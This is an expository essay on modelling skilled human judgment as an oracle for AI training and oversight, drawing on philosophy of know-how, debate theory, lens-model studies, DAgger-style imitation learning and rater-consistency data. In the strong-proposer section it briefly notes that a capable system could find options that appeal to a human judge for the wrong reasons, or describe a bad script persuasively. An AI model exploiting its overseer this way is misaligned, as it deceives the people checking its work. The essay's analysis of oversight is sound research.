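In 2001 the philosophers Jason Stanley and Timothy Williamson argued that knowing how is a kind of factual knowledge. Roughly, to know how to swim is to know that a particular way of moving is a way to swim. Such knowledge resembles a hidden type more than an oracle, because every performance draws on one fixed piece of information.

The obvious objection is that someone could know the fact and still be unable to swim. An instructor might point at a swimmer and truthfully tell a beginner, "That is a way in which you could swim too." Defenders of the theory often answer that someone who can swim knows the same fact under a *practical mode of presentation*, a way of thinking about it that is tied to action. Glick (2015) argues in *Practical modes of presentation* that this doesn't solve the problem. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes Carlotta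 Pavese's attempt to make the idea precise by comparing such a mode to a computer program, which breaks a task into steps that the machine can already carry out.

If Pavese is right, a system could learn a person's θ and still lack the skill. Suppose the nurse's whole rule were to send through anyone who sounds frightened. A system that can't hear fear in a voice could learn this rule from one sentence but couldn't apply it, and would need a longer rule that spelled out how frightened people sound.

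Stanley and Williamson (2017), in *Skill*, later gave an account closer to the oracle model. They describe a skill as a disposition to acquire the knowledge needed to guide an action, and that knowledge differs from one situation to the next. A good conversationalist, for example, knows at one moment to speak and at another to stay quiet. On this account, skilled people still act on facts they know, but the skill itself works like a function from situations to answers.

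One of their observations favours keeping a separate parameter for the person's goal. Only a very skilled player can lose on purpose without appearing to. An oracle that returned this player's moves would look like a weak player, but a model with a hidden goal could represent a strong player who wants to lose.

### Moral judgment without a code

In *Virtue and Reason*, McDowell (1979) argued that no set of rules can capture a mature moral outlook. However subtle the rules are, there will be cases where applying them mechanically seems wrong even to the person who wrote them. Being kind often means sparing someone's feelings, but sometimes another person's rights matter more, and a kind person can tell when.

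McDowell supported this with an example from Ludwig Wittgenstein. Someone who has been adding 2 reaches 1000 and continues with 1004, 1008. Neither the numbers they wrote earlier nor their explanation that they were adding 2 each time ruled this out. Similarly, the nurse's past verdicts do not determine the next one.

McDowell thought we can be confident about what people will do next because we share a sense of which things are similar, and that positing a rule inside the person's head adds nothing to this confidence. This shared sense also explains how pupils can go on to new cases after a few examples and some discussion. In the models' terms, it serves as a prior over functions.

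This argument is a problem for a θ whose format the designer chooses in advance, such as 20 weights and a threshold, but it doesn't show that no θ could work. If 20 yes-or-no facts describe every case, a table giving the verdict for each combination of facts is already a complete code, so McDowell's claim matters only when no fixed list of facts can describe every case. He also accepted that a physiological mechanism could give scientific grounds for predicting someone's behaviour, so a neural network that predicted a person's moral judgments would not refute him. Its weights are not principles that anyone could state and apply.

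H avoids the problem of codification, but it can leave out noticing the fact that matters, which McDowell considered a central part of moral skill. In his example, someone misses a pleasant party to comfort a friend in trouble. If a query reads "Your friend is in trouble and wants comforting. Should you skip the party?", whoever wrote it has already picked out the fact that matters.

### Finding the one acceptable design

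Suppose the new script for call handlers has 20 optional questions, each of which can be in or out, and the nurse would accept exactly one of the 1,048,576 combinations. Two kinds of oracle could represent the nurse:

- A *verdict oracle* receives a complete script and answers "acceptable" or "not acceptable".
- A *generator oracle* receives a request for a script and returns an acceptable one.

The generator oracle solves the problem in one query. With the verdict oracle, finding the script is another needle-in-a-haystack search. A system that knows nothing about the nurse's preferences would have to submit about half of the 1,048,576 scripts on average, and possibly all of them. Judging half of them at one a minute, eight hours a day, would take the nurse about three years without a day off.

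A different kind of yes-or-no question is far more efficient. The system represents each script as 20 bits, with 1 for each question the script includes and 0 for each one it leaves out. It then asks, "Does an acceptable script start with these bits?"

1. It asks about 1. If the answer is no, the script must start with 0.
2. It asks about 01. If the answer is yes, it keeps those two bits.
3. It asks about 011, and continues in this way, settling one more bit with each answer.

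Twenty questions reveal the whole script. The method also works if several scripts are acceptable, because at least one of them always starts with the bits chosen so far.

This is a *search-to-decision reduction*, which finds a solution by asking a series of questions about whether one exists. Brown-Cohen and colleagues state their definitions for problems with yes-or-no answers and note that such reductions extend these definitions to problems with longer answers.

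The method works well when a partial solution leaves a smaller problem of the same kind. If you fill in one square of a sudoku, for example, what remains is another sudoku. A program that can determine whether any partly completed sudoku has a solution can therefore find a solution by testing entries in turn. The verdict oracle, however, judges only complete scripts.

Few people could answer the questions about partial scripts either. The first question covers 524,288 scripts, the second covers 262,144, and only the twentieth covers a single script. A nurse who could judge only complete scripts might have to examine 1,048,575 of them to answer all twenty questions, which would move the search from the system to the nurse without shortening it.

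A nurse who can write the script could easily answer a different set of 20 questions. The nurse first writes the script privately, and the system then asks whether it includes each optional question. Yes-or-no answers can therefore convey something new, but only after the person has produced it, and a verdict oracle has no step in which the person does so.

A generator oracle has limits too. If the nurse would accept many scripts, seeing one of them doesn't tell the system whether its own script is acceptable. People can also be much better at judging than at producing. Ryle wrote that it "does not take genius to recognise genius", and that a good drama critic may be a mediocre actor.

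### The AI proposes and the person judges

In debate theory, the AI system does the inventing. Brown-Cohen and colleagues call a proposed solution w to a problem x a *witness*. They define a class of problems, written NP^O, in which

the answer to x is "yes" if and only if M^O(x, w) = 1 for some witness w,

where w must not be too long. M is again a program that consults the person, and here it checks a proposed solution. In a *debate with a witness*, prover A writes down w, and the provers then debate whether M would accept it, using the protocols described earlier.

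In the caffeine example, prover A, instead of the researcher, would write the plan for reviewing the studies. It would also justify each step and carry out the plan. Human raters would again judge only a step that prover B disputed.

In the theorems for these debates, the honest prover receives the witness as an input, so the work of finding it isn't counted. If A is a poor planner, it may lose because its plan is bad, even though a good one exists. A rater might know a better plan but has no way to suggest it under the protocol. The guarantees depend only on the raters' verdicts, not on whether the raters have ever had ideas of their own.

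Capable provers could also answer the questions about partial scripts. If A claimed that no acceptable script starts with 1, B could refute this by producing one that does, and the nurse would only have to judge that script. This again depends on an AI system finding the script.

### Other ways for a person to answer

Comparisons, corrections, demonstrations and free text let the person contribute more. For the script with 20 optional questions, they compare as follows:

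| What the nurse gives | Most queries needed to find the one acceptable script | What the nurse can add |
|---|---|---|
| A verdict | 1,048,576 | Approval or rejection |
| A comparison of two scripts | 20 if the nurse prefers the script with fewer wrong choices; 524,288 if all unacceptable scripts are equally bad | A ranking of the system's proposals |
| A correction of one wrong choice | 20 | A change the system did not propose |
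| A demonstration | 1 | A complete script |
| Free text | 1 if the nurse describes the script | A question or reason outside the 20 options |

Comparisons are efficient only if the nurse can tell which of two unacceptable scripts is closer to being right. The system can then change one choice at a time and ask which version is better. If all the unacceptable scripts look equally bad, comparing them in pairs only halves the search.

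A correction requires the nurse to produce something, even if only a small change. Ryle's chess player might have forgotten how to state the rules but could still teach a beginner by making correct moves and cancelling wrong ones. Demonstrations add whole examples, but the learner has to work out which features matter, so McDowell's pupils also receive some explanation.

Free text is the only one of these that lets the nurse go beyond the 20 options. The nurse might write, "Listen for whether they can finish a sentence", which would add a 21st item to the script. The system then has to interpret what the nurse wrote. McDowell points out that examples of how to live come with an implied "and so on", which relies on the listener having understood how to continue.

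### When a strong proposer is enough

If an AI system can produce excellent proposals, the person may not need to invent anything. Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of AlphaZero, a program that plays the board game Go better than any human. No human can tell it what move to make next, but it could learn by playing against itself because checking who won a finished game is easy. Similarly, a nurse could choose a better script than any nurse would have written.

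This works if the system can reach a good option and the person can recognise it. Suppose that each of the system's proposals is good with probability q, and that the nurse accepts a good script with probability s and a bad one with probability f. Here "good" means that the nurse would still approve of the script after using it for a year. If the nurse's errors are independent from one proposal to the next, the share of accepted scripts that are good is

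q·s / (q·s + (1 − q)·f).

With s = 0.9 and f = 0.05, the results are:

| Chance that a proposal is good | Average number of proposals before the nurse accepts one | Share of accepted scripts that are good |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 2 | 95% |
| 1 in 10 | 7 | 67% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 20 | 2% |

A nurse accurate enough to work with a strong proposer can therefore be nearly useless with a weak one. In Go, f is 0 because the rules determine the winner, so a weak player can keep trying until it finds a winning strategy. No rule determines whether a script is good. A more capable system could also raise f by finding scripts that appeal to the nurse for the wrong reasons.

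The chance q can be exactly 0, no matter how capable the system is within its format. If the system can only choose which of the 20 optional questions to include, it will never propose a question about breathing that is not among them, and the nurse's verdicts can't add it. A system that writes scripts in free text could propose that question.

The person may also fail to recognise a good option at first. Ryle held that judging a craft takes some competence in it, so a critic of prose must at least know how to write. McDowell added that seeing a case correctly can take effort, and that a skilful description sometimes helps. A debater could use such a description to help the nurse appreciate an unfamiliar script, but also to make a bad script look good.

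## Do answers about described cases match what skilled people do?

The nurse's job is to take telephone calls, not to judge written cases. When we use the oracle model, we assume that a skilled person's answers about described cases match what that person does on the job, so that anyone can sample the skill by describing cases and recording the answers. Psychologists and roboticists have tested versions of this assumption. It holds well for jobs that already consist of reading a record and giving a verdict, and poorly for jobs that consist of steering something.

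### Models that predict better than the experts they copy

The best evidence in favour comes from clinical psychology. In *Man Versus Model of Man*, Goldberg (1970) reanalysed the judgments of 29 clinical psychologists who had each rated 861 psychiatric patients from "least psychotic" to "most psychotic", using only the patients' scores on the 11 scales of the MMPI, a personality questionnaire. Each patient already had a clear diagnosis of psychosis or neurosis. Goldberg fitted a weighted sum of the 11 scores to each psychologist's ratings, without using the diagnoses. He then checked both the ratings and the weighted sums against the diagnoses.

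For 25 of the 29 psychologists, the weighted sum was more accurate than the person it came from. The typical psychologist's ratings correlated 0.28 with the diagnoses, and the typical model's correlated 0.31. When Goldberg built the models from only 86 patients and compared them with the psychologists on the other 775, the models were still more accurate 72 per cent of the time.

A model fitted to a psychologist's ratings can predict diagnoses better than the ratings themselves do, because people are inconsistent. A bored or tired psychologist may rate the same profile differently on different days, for reasons unrelated to the patient. Fitting one set of weights to many ratings averages out this variation. Suppose a steady rule accounts for 64 per cent of the variance in a psychologist's ratings and random variation accounts for the rest. The ratings then correlate with the rule at √0.64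 = 0.8. If the rule correlates with the diagnoses at 0.50, the ratings correlate with them at only 0.8 × 0.50 = 0.40, while a model that recovered the rule exactly would correlate with them at 0.50.

The model also throws something away, since it ignores any pattern that isn't a weighted sum. Goldberg used the *lens model equation* to compare the gain with the loss:

r_judge = G·R_e·R_s + C·√(1 − R_e²)·√(1 − R_s²)

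r_model = G·R_e

Here r_judge and r_model are the correlations of the judge and the model with the diagnoses, and the other terms are:

- R_e is how well the best weighted sum of the scores predicts the diagnoses.
- R_s is how well a weighted sum predicts the judge's ratings.
- G is the correlation between those two weighted sums.
- C is the correlation between what the two sums leave unexplained. It is positive if the judge notices real patterns that no weighted sum can express.

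The average values were G = 0.68, R_e = 0.46, R_s = 0.77 and C = 0.08. The model therefore scores 0.68 × 0.46 = 0.31. The psychologist loses 0.07 of this by departing from the weighted sum and regains a little under 0.05 by noticing other patterns. When Goldberg averaged the ratings of all 29 psychologists, most of the random variation cancelled out. The averaged ratings scored 0.35 and their model only 0.33, because there was little noise left to remove and the model still left out the other patterns.

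*Determinants of linear judgment* (2008), a meta-analysis by Natalia Karelaia and Robin Hogarth, compiles the terms of this equation for 249 tasks studied over about five decades, partly to establish when a model should replace the judge. *A Critical Meta-Analysis of Lens Model Studies in Human Judgment and Decision-Making* argues that earlier meta-analyses did not properly correct for measurement error or for outcomes split into two categories, as Goldberg's were. These flaws distort comparisons between studies, but they matter less within Goldberg's study because judge and model were tested on the same diagnoses.

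A more serious doubt is whether the models succeed because they capture the judge. Dawes (1972), in *Slitting the Decision Maker's Throat with Occam's Razor*, reported that weighted sums with random weights also predicted better than real judges, as long as each cue counted in the right direction. Weighted sums tend to resemble each other even when their weights differ. If two nurses gave each of 20 unrelated and equally common facts a random weight between 0 and 1, their totals would typically correlate at about 0.75. *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* describes an even simpler scheme, in which every cue gets the same weight, and its use in choosing bullets for the Denver police. It did matter which judge was modelled in Goldberg's data, though, where the models' correlations with the diagnoses ranged from 0.16 to 0.43.

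The psychologists' task also suited the oracle model unusually well, because it consisted of answering questions about described cases. In one of Goldberg's own examples, which is closer to triage, a psychologist at a suicide prevention centre takes calls and notes facts such as how serious any earlier attempts were and whether the caller has a weapon. A formula could combine these facts more consistently than the psychologist does, but somebody would still have to get them from the caller.

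### Running a factory and answering questions about it

In *On the Relationship between Task Performance and Associated Verbalizable Knowledge* (Berry and Broadbent, 1984), people ran a simulated sugar factory by choosing how many workers to employ on each turn, then filled in a questionnaire about how the factory behaved. Practice made them better at running the factory but no better at answering the questions, while verbal instruction improved only their answers.

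The factory follows a simple equation that is hard to guess from experience:

output = 2 × workers − previous output

with workers in hundreds and output in thousands of tons, both limited to whole numbers from 1 to 12. On about two thirds of turns, the output also shifts by one step at random. The target was 9,000 tons. Without the random shifts, a manager who starts at 6,000 tons and keeps 900 workers gets 12,000 tons, then 6,000, then 12,000 again.

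In nine of Berry and Broadbent's ten comparisons, people who ran the factory better gave worse answers, although only one of these correlations was statistically significant on its own. Some psychologists took this as evidence of two separate kinds of learning, one of which people cannot put into words. Buchner, Funke and Berry (1995), in *Negative Correlations between Control Performance and Verbalizable Knowledge*, proposed the simpler explanation that poor managers see more of the situations the questionnaire covers. The questionnaire sampled from all 144 combinations of previous output and workforce, and good managers see few of these because they stay near the target.

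They tested this on 38 students who ran the factory for 60 turns. In the second half, students who encountered more combinations hit the target less often (a correlation of −0.40) and answered more questions correctly (0.37). Students were right on 56 per cent of questions about combinations they had met and 39 per cent of the others. In a second experiment, however, students whose target kept changing saw more combinations than students with a fixed target but answered fewer questions correctly (8.2 out of 24, compared with 9.7).

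Even if people really can't describe the factory, this is weaker evidence against the oracle model than it seems. The questions were about what the factory would do next. To sample the managers' skill, they should have been about how many workers the managers would hire. If that choice depends only on the last output, the whole skill is a list of 12 answers, and someone could know all 12 without being able to predict the result of a foolish choice. Berry and Broadbent's result shows that practice need not give a person a usable theory of the system, but the oracle model doesn't assume that it does.

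### Cases nobody can judge

Some questions also fall outside anyone's skill. Eric Baum and Kevin Lang had a method for training a neural network that made up its own examples and asked for their labels. It worked when a formula supplied the labels, on problems where they found that ordinary training stalled at 90 per cent accuracy after 150 hours of computing. In 1992 they reported that people could not reliably label the images it made up when the task was to recognise handwritten digits. To find the border between a 5 and a 7, the method would ask about an image midway between the two, much as a system can find a nurse's severity cutoff by repeated halving. To a person, that image looked like a random blur.

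In the oracle model's notation, H is undefined on part of X. The 20 facts about a caller have the same problem. If one of them is "is under a year old" and another is "is over 65", a quarter of the 1,048,576 combinations describe nobody. The nurse could answer "no such caller", but that reply doesn't help a method that needs to find the border between "now" and "can wait". If the form allows only two answers, the nurse will have to pick one, and the system will record that choice as judgment.

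Keeping to real cases would avoid this. Unfortunately, a system that learns by imitation needs answers about situations that skilled people rarely get into.

### Why a learner asks about its own mistakes

*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) describes an experiment in which a program learned to play Super Mario Bros. by copying an expert player that was also a program. The learner often got stuck against obstacles. The expert always jumped well before reaching one, so its games contained no example of how to get free.

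Such errors can build up quickly. Suppose that a task takes T steps and that the learner chooses wrongly with probability ε in the situations the expert visits. In the worst case, one mistake leads somewhere unfamiliar, where every later choice is wrong too. A first mistake at step t then brings T − t + 1 mistakes in all. Its probability is at most ε, so the expected total is at most

ε·(T + (T − 1) + … + 1) = ε·T(T + 1)/2,

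which is of order εT². For ε = 0.01 and T = 100, this is 50.5. The exact figure is 37, because the learner is less likely to get as far as a late step without having slipped already. In a milder example that Ross and colleagues credit to Kääriäinen, where a second mistake can cancel the first, the total is still 29. Someone who tested the learner only on the expert's situations would have expected 1.

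Their remedy, *DAgger* (short for dataset aggregation), was to ask the expert about the situations that the learner gets into:

1. The expert performs the task, and the learner trains on the recording.
2. The learner performs the task, and the expert gives the right action for each situation it reaches.
3. The learner trains again on all the answers collected so far, and the process returns to step 2.

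If the trained learner errs with probability ε in the situations it reaches itself, it makes εT mistakes on average over T steps. With the same numbers as before, that is 1 mistake instead of 37.

Some mistakes add more than one step's worth of cost. Let u be the most that a single wrong choice can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. Suppose the expert first makes every choice in a run, and the learner then takes over the first choice, the first two, and so on. Each extra step given to the learner adds at most uε, because the learner differs from the expert with probability ε and each difference adds at most u. After T steps, the added cost is at most uεT. If εT is 1 and no mistake adds more than 5, the bound is 5. If one mistake can ruin the whole run, u may be 100, and the guarantee is no better than for plain imitation.

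The comparison also uses the same ε in both cases, though recovering from trouble may be harder to learn than avoiding it. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey, notes that DAgger's bounds depend on the error the learner can achieve in the situations it visits. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (2024) questions whether the gap between the two kinds of imitation is fundamental or could disappear with better algorithms or analysis.

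Asking about the learner's situations can help a great deal. Ross and colleagues had a human expert teach a program to steer a racing kart on a track floating in space. With plain imitation, extra laps of demonstration brought no improvement, because the laps were all alike. With DAgger, the kart stopped falling off after 15 rounds of about a thousand answers each. *Plan-Conditioned Imitation for Robust Object Retrieval under Self-Occlusion in Dense Clutter* (2026) separates the effect of the situations from the effect of having more answers. A simulated robot succeeded 66.7 per cent of the time when trained on 26,373 answers about the teacher's own situations, and 87.8 per cent when the same number of answers came from a process that included the learner's situations. Quadrupling the answers about the teacher's situations raised success only to 78.8 per cent. The teacher in this study was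 a program, which answers as easily about situations that have gone wrong as about normal ones.

### Answering without the controls

People find this much harder. In *Learning Monocular Reactive UAV Control in Cluttered Natural Environments* (Ross, Melik-Barkhudarov and colleagues, 2012), a small drone learned to fly between trees by the same method. While the drone flew itself, a pilot watched its camera feed and moved a joystick to show the correct turn. The computer recorded these commands but did not carry them out.

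The pilots could easily tell whether the drone should go left or right, but they had trouble showing how far. The drone did not respond to the joystick, so they often turned too much. They also reacted late because they had to respond to the drone's unexpected movements instead of carrying out their own plan. The researchers added a line on the screen that showed roughly where each command would take the drone, and replayed the flights at a third of normal speed. With these aids, the drone learned well enough to pass more than 680 trees over 3.4 kilometres.

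Some of the remaining crashes happened because the camera's view was too narrow. The drone would turn away from one tree and hit another just outside the picture. This caused 29 per cent of failures in the sparser of two test areas. The second tree was missing from the question, just as the caller's breathing is missing from the 20 facts. A person walking through the wood would have turned their head or remembered the second tree.

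Laskey, Chuck and colleagues (2016), in *Comparing Human-Centric and Robot-Centric Sampling for Robot Deep Learning from Demonstrations*, compared teaching a robot by demonstration with teaching it by marking what it should have done. Ten students taught a robot arm to push one object clear of a cluster. Each gave 20 demonstrations with a game controller. They then gave 40 more and, separately, watched 40 of the robot's own attempts at half speed and marked with a mouse what it should have done. Robots trained only on demonstrations succeeded about 60 per cent of the time, and those trained partly on the marked videos about 40 per cent.

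Five of the students then tried to reproduce their own demonstrations in the marking program. This is close to an ideal test of the oracle model, because the people and situations stayed the same and only the way of responding changed. The correlation between what they had done and what they marked was 0.60 for rotating the arm and 0.22 for extending it, so the marks accounted for 36 per cent of the variation in rotation and 5 per cent in extension. Because there were only five students, and they used a mouse in place of a game controller, the exact figures may reflect the marking program as much as the students.

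Besides poor answers, the robot's failed attempts may also have lowered the success rate, because they led to situations that needed complicated recoveries, which are harder to learn. Laskey and colleagues proved that this can make DAgger fail even when every answer is correct. In a simple example, a learner can only go always left or always right. The expert goes left at the first fork, but if chance or error leads to the right-hand branch, the best choices from there are right and right again. If unlucky early demonstrations make the learner start with "always right", each run brings the answers left, right, right. Most of the answers are therefore "right", and the learner never switches to "always left", which is the better policy. A learner that could tell the forks apart would not have this problem, and in simulations with more flexible learners and a computed expert, both ways of teaching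 worked equally well.

### Taking over instead of answering

Many recent robotics projects let the person act. The robot works by itself until the person takes over, fixes a problem and hands back control. *Policy-Calibrated DAgger* (2026) notes that constant switching between robot and expert makes good corrections difficult, so in one common version the person decides when to step in.

The equipment shows how much a correction depends on when and how the operator takes over. In *Towards High-DoF Dexterous Manipulation through VLA Post-Training* (2026), the operator can return a robot hand to any point in the previous five seconds and start the correction before the error has grown. A display compares the operator's pose with the robot's, and control then passes to the operator gradually over two seconds. In *Learning to Fold* (2026), which describes the winning online entry in a clothes-folding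 contest, the control arms follow the robot's movements so the operator can grab them without a jolt. Training gives the most weight to the person's corrections and progressively less to the five seconds before each takeover, when the robot was presumably going wrong.

*Pixel-UMI* (2026) reports that two rounds of corrections collected in this way raised a robot's average progress in folding a box and hanging up a jacket from 7 per cent to 51 and then 80 per cent. Training on only the takeovers from each corrected run resulted in 70 per cent.

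However, putting people at the controls doesn't restore the whole skill. In *Q-OIL*, Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues (2026) recorded eight people, all familiar with remote control, supervising a simulated robot on three tasks. They scored each action by dividing the number of steps left to the goal after it by the number left after the best available action, so higher scores are worse. The average was 1.91 in ordinary demonstrations and 3.16 when people took over from the robot, and 30 per cent of takeovers moved the robot further from the goal. The scores relied on a program trained on the same tasks, so they may undervalue sensible strategies that differ from the program's. Still, the difference suggests that, whether people act or answer, part of the difficulty is starting from a bad situation they didn't create. Teegavarapu and colleagues therefore use corrections as hints about what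 to explore and don't train the robot simply to copy them.

They also studied when people take over from the robot. People took over when the robot had stopped getting closer to the goal. The quality of its current action was almost the same whether or not people took over. A rule based on recent progress detected 61 per cent of takeovers, compared with 45 per cent for a rule based on the current action. Both rules raised many false alarms, and only 17.5 per cent of the progress rule's predictions were correct, so much about people's timing remains unexplained.

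The timing of a correction also carries information about the person's goal, which *Enhancing Goal Inference via Correction Timing* (2026) studies using 3,585 corrections by 120 people. Timing also depends on what people expect of the robot. In *Effects of Robot Competency and Motion Legibility on Human Correction Feedback* (2025), 60 people watched robots move objects. When the movements were easy to read, people were more alert to possible failures by a competent robot than by an incompetent one.

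Some systems now avoid asking people the most awkward questions. *Old Experience, New Lessons* (2026) trains later versions of a robot's program on human corrections, then uses them to supply new answers for situations that earlier versions got into. This spares people the strain of labelling those situations, but it relies on the program having learned the right lesson from the corrections.

### What a question would have to include

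Skilled people's answers match their practice best when their work is to judge a fixed record. A psychologist who reads test profiles, or a lawyer who checks contract clauses, does much the same thing when answering a query as at work. Answers also match practice better on broad choices than on exact amounts, as with the drone pilots' choices between left and right. The match is worst for skills that depend on continuous adjustment, because each movement normally responds to the effect of the last one.

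For those skills, a question has to include feedback. The line on the pilots' screen gave them a little, by showing the effect of an answer before they settled on it. For the nurse, the equivalent would be hearing how a caller reacts to being told to wait.

The nurse also has to learn the facts by asking the caller questions, and a written case with all 20 facts filled in omits this part of the job. The oracle model can represent it if a query marks each fact "yes", "no" or "not yet known", and if the answer can be either a verdict or the next question to ask. There are then 3²⁰ possible queries, about 3.5 billion, instead of about a million.

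Timing is harder to fit in, because an oracle answers when someone queries it, but a good supervisor also knows when to interrupt. One could treat silence as the answer "leave it alone". If the system checked ten times a second, a person watching a robot for a minute would then give 600 answers, nearly all the same. Nobody could collect these by asking, but a system that lets the person take over collects them automatically. However, silence may also mean that the person was looking elsewhere. Each query would also need to include the last few seconds, because people judge progress rather than single moments.

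A query with all these features is close to a simulated telephone call, and takes the nurse about as long as a real one. Recording the nurse at work would take up less of the nurse's time, but the recordings would cover only the situations the nurse encounters, and a system that takes calls itself will encounter others.

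## What if the person is inconsistent, or wrong in a regular way?

Even when a question reproduces a whole telephone call, the nurse may give a different answer next week, or the same wrong answer every time. Asking again helps if the errors are independent, but if the nurse makes the same error each time, the repeated answers only make it look correct.

### Asking the same question again

A stochastic oracle gives independent answers to repeated questions, so it allows for fresh error. Suppose that the nurse gives the wrong verdict on any caller with probability 0.2, regardless of earlier answers. If the system asks three times and takes the majority, it goes wrong only when at least two of the three answers are wrong, which has probability

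3 × 0.2² × 0.8 + 0.2³ = 0.104.

A different nurse might always misjudge one caller in five and never err about the others. One answer from this nurse is wrong just as often, but the error is persistent and the majority is no better than a single answer. A third nurse might always misjudge one caller in ten, and err about the rest with a fresh probability of 1/9. The table gives the share of callers that the system gets wrong:

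| Kind of error | One answer | Majority of three | Majority of five | Very many answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All fresh | 20% | 10.4% | 5.8% | 0% |
| Half fresh, half persistent | 20% | 13.1% | 11.0% | 10% |
| All persistent | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% |

Putting the question to several nurses would measure the judgment of a population instead of this nurse's. Suppose that 60 per cent of nurses would always send a certain caller straight through (a verdict of "now") and the other 40 per cent never would. A majority of 101 nurses chosen at random would say "now" about 98 per cent of the time. If the nurse being modelled is among the 40 per cent, polling more nurses increases the system's confidence in a verdict that this nurse would never give.

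### How often do people repeat their answers?

If each answer to a yes-or-no question is independently wrong with probability e, two answers to the same question match with probability (1 − e)² + e², which is 0.68 for e = 0.2. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) reports the same figure for real people. Its participants compared pairs of AI-written replies to questions they had once asked ChatGPT. Only one reply in each pair drew on personal information about them. Three days later, ten participants judged 75 of the comparisons again without seeing their first choices, and they preferred the same reply in 51 of them (68 per cent). They chose the same reply 74 per cent of the time when they had first called it "much better", and 59 per cent when they had called it "slightly better". The noisy-choice formula predicts a difference in this direction, since people should waver more when the replies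 are closer in value to them.

With so few comparisons, the true rate could easily be anywhere from 57 to 79 per cent. The participants could also answer "about the same", so some of the 24 mismatches may have come from participants switching to that answer.

Another problem with inferring an error rate of 0.2 from the 68 per cent is that people might have a settled preference about 36 per cent of the pairs and answer the rest at random. Their answers would match by luck on half of the remaining pairs, which again gives 68 per cent, but repeating the question could not reveal a preference on those pairs because there is none. Asking a third time wouldn't distinguish the two explanations, because under both, all three answers would match on 52 per cent of pairs. Asking four times would, given enough pairs. Answers would split two against two on 15 per cent of pairs if everyone errs at a rate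 of 0.2, and on 24 per cent if people answer at random where they have no preference.

How often people agree with their earlier answers also puts no useful limit on persistent error, because people who repeat a mistake agree with themselves. If they always chose the wrong reply for one pair in five, and had an independent 28 per cent chance of error each time they judged any other pair, they would still match their earlier answers 68 per cent of the time. About 42 per cent of their answers would be wrong.

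Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that many answers in the data used to train AI systems are like the coin tosses. They examined PRISM and PluriHarms, two collections in which people rate AI replies or requests on scales of up to 100 points. When one person had rated two very similar items, they counted a gap of at least 15 points as a conflict. They found conflicts in 136 of 683 such pairs in PRISM (20 per cent) and 240 of 673 in PluriHarms (36 per cent). One person rated a chatbot's friendly reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. Another rated the harm of two requests for help in sabotaging a nuclear reactor at 100 and 0, although only the wording differed.

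In 44 of the PRISM conflicts, the person had rated exactly the same exchange twice. Ghafouri and colleagues classified 25 of these as "non-attitudes", where the person probably had no opinion to report. In another 14, they thought the person had formed a preference on the spot. For example, someone rated a neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model at 87 and later at 54, perhaps because it seemed balanced the first time and evasive the second. Averaging many such ratings would at least show how often each consideration prevails, whereas averaging ratings of "Hi there!" would not measure any opinion.

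In PluriHarms, the less consistent half of the raters also gave harm ratings 13 points lower on average. Removing the most inconsistent raters changed the majority verdict on 18.6 per cent of the prompts. Part of this gap in ratings may come from the scale, because someone who rates nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent. Even so, pooling ratings does not cancel the errors if the least consistent raters also tend to be the most lenient.

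A study with a different task found much steadier answers. Qiu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens*, asked eight people to rate how similar two AI replies were on a scale from 1 to 5. Each person saw three of the pairs again at least a dozen items later, with the two replies swapped. Across the 24 repeats, 16 ratings of overall similarity were identical to the first, as were 18 ratings of similarity in form and 19 of similarity in meaning. No rating moved by more than one point.

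Several differences between the studies could explain this. People gave the second ratings in the same session, so they may have remembered the first. A change from 4 to 5 is also a milder inconsistency than a reversed preference. Similarity may also be easier to judge consistently than quality. A reader can check on the page whether two texts make the same points, but choosing the better text requires weighing qualities such as accuracy and tone, and the weights may shift. If so, triage decisions should be closer in consistency to the similarity ratings when callers have clear symptoms, and closer to the preferences when the symptoms are borderline.

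Qiu and colleagues' data also show why asking other people is a poor substitute for asking the same person again. Raters repeated their own ratings most exactly when judging similarity of meaning, but they agreed with each other least on it. Agreement between raters was 0.33 for meaning and 0.61 for form, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. Raters seem to have had fairly stable but different ideas of "the same meaning".

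A rater's idea can also be stable but wrong for the task. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that a rater who always takes "helpful" to mean "informative" will pass every test of consistency. Calling this a mistake requires some standard other than the rater's own answers.

### What makes an answer wrong?

Debate theory usually avoids the question by letting H define the correct answer. If H is a nurse who always misses heart attacks that come without chest pain, the nurse's answers in those cases still count as correct. The philosopher Saul Kripke raised a similar difficulty about meaning in *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982).

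Kripke asked what makes it true that someone means addition by "+", a puzzle much like Wittgenstein's example of adding 2. In the version in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kripke's Wittgenstein*, you have never added numbers as large as 57, and you now answer 125 when asked for 68 + 57. A sceptic suggests that by "+" you have always meant "quaddition", which gives the ordinary sum when both numbers are below 57 and gives 5 otherwise. The challenge is to find a fact about you that shows the sceptic is wrong.

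One natural reply is that you would have answered 125 if anyone had asked. *A Dilemma for Dispositional Answers to Kripkenstein's Challenge* (Guardo, 2023) gives the general version of this view, that people mean addition if, under certain conditions, they are disposed to answer every such question with the sum. On this view, the contents of H determine what a person means, since H also consists of the answers the person would give.

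Kripke objected that people's dispositions include dispositions to make mistakes. Someone who regularly forgets to carry will answer 115 when asked for 68 + 57. If the answers they would give determine what they mean, they mean some other operation and are performing it flawlessly. We would normally say that they mean addition and get it wrong, which requires a standard that their answers can fail to meet. Kripke therefore held that the relation between meaning and future use is "normative, not descriptive".

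The qualification "under certain conditions" excludes some errors. We could say that H contains the verdicts the nurse gives when rested and undisturbed, so a slip at the end of a night shift doesn't count. But someone who forgets to carry digits may do so even when rested. If we define good conditions as those in which people answer correctly, we have assumed the standard that the conditions were supposed to supply.

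Guardo argues that the view fails even if its defenders can deal with mistakes, because the sceptic's doubt also applies to questions you have already answered. Even if you have answered "125" to the same question many times, the sceptic can still ask why that answer fits what you meant. Repeating an answer shows only that it is stable, and the same is true of a repeat test of a nurse's verdicts.

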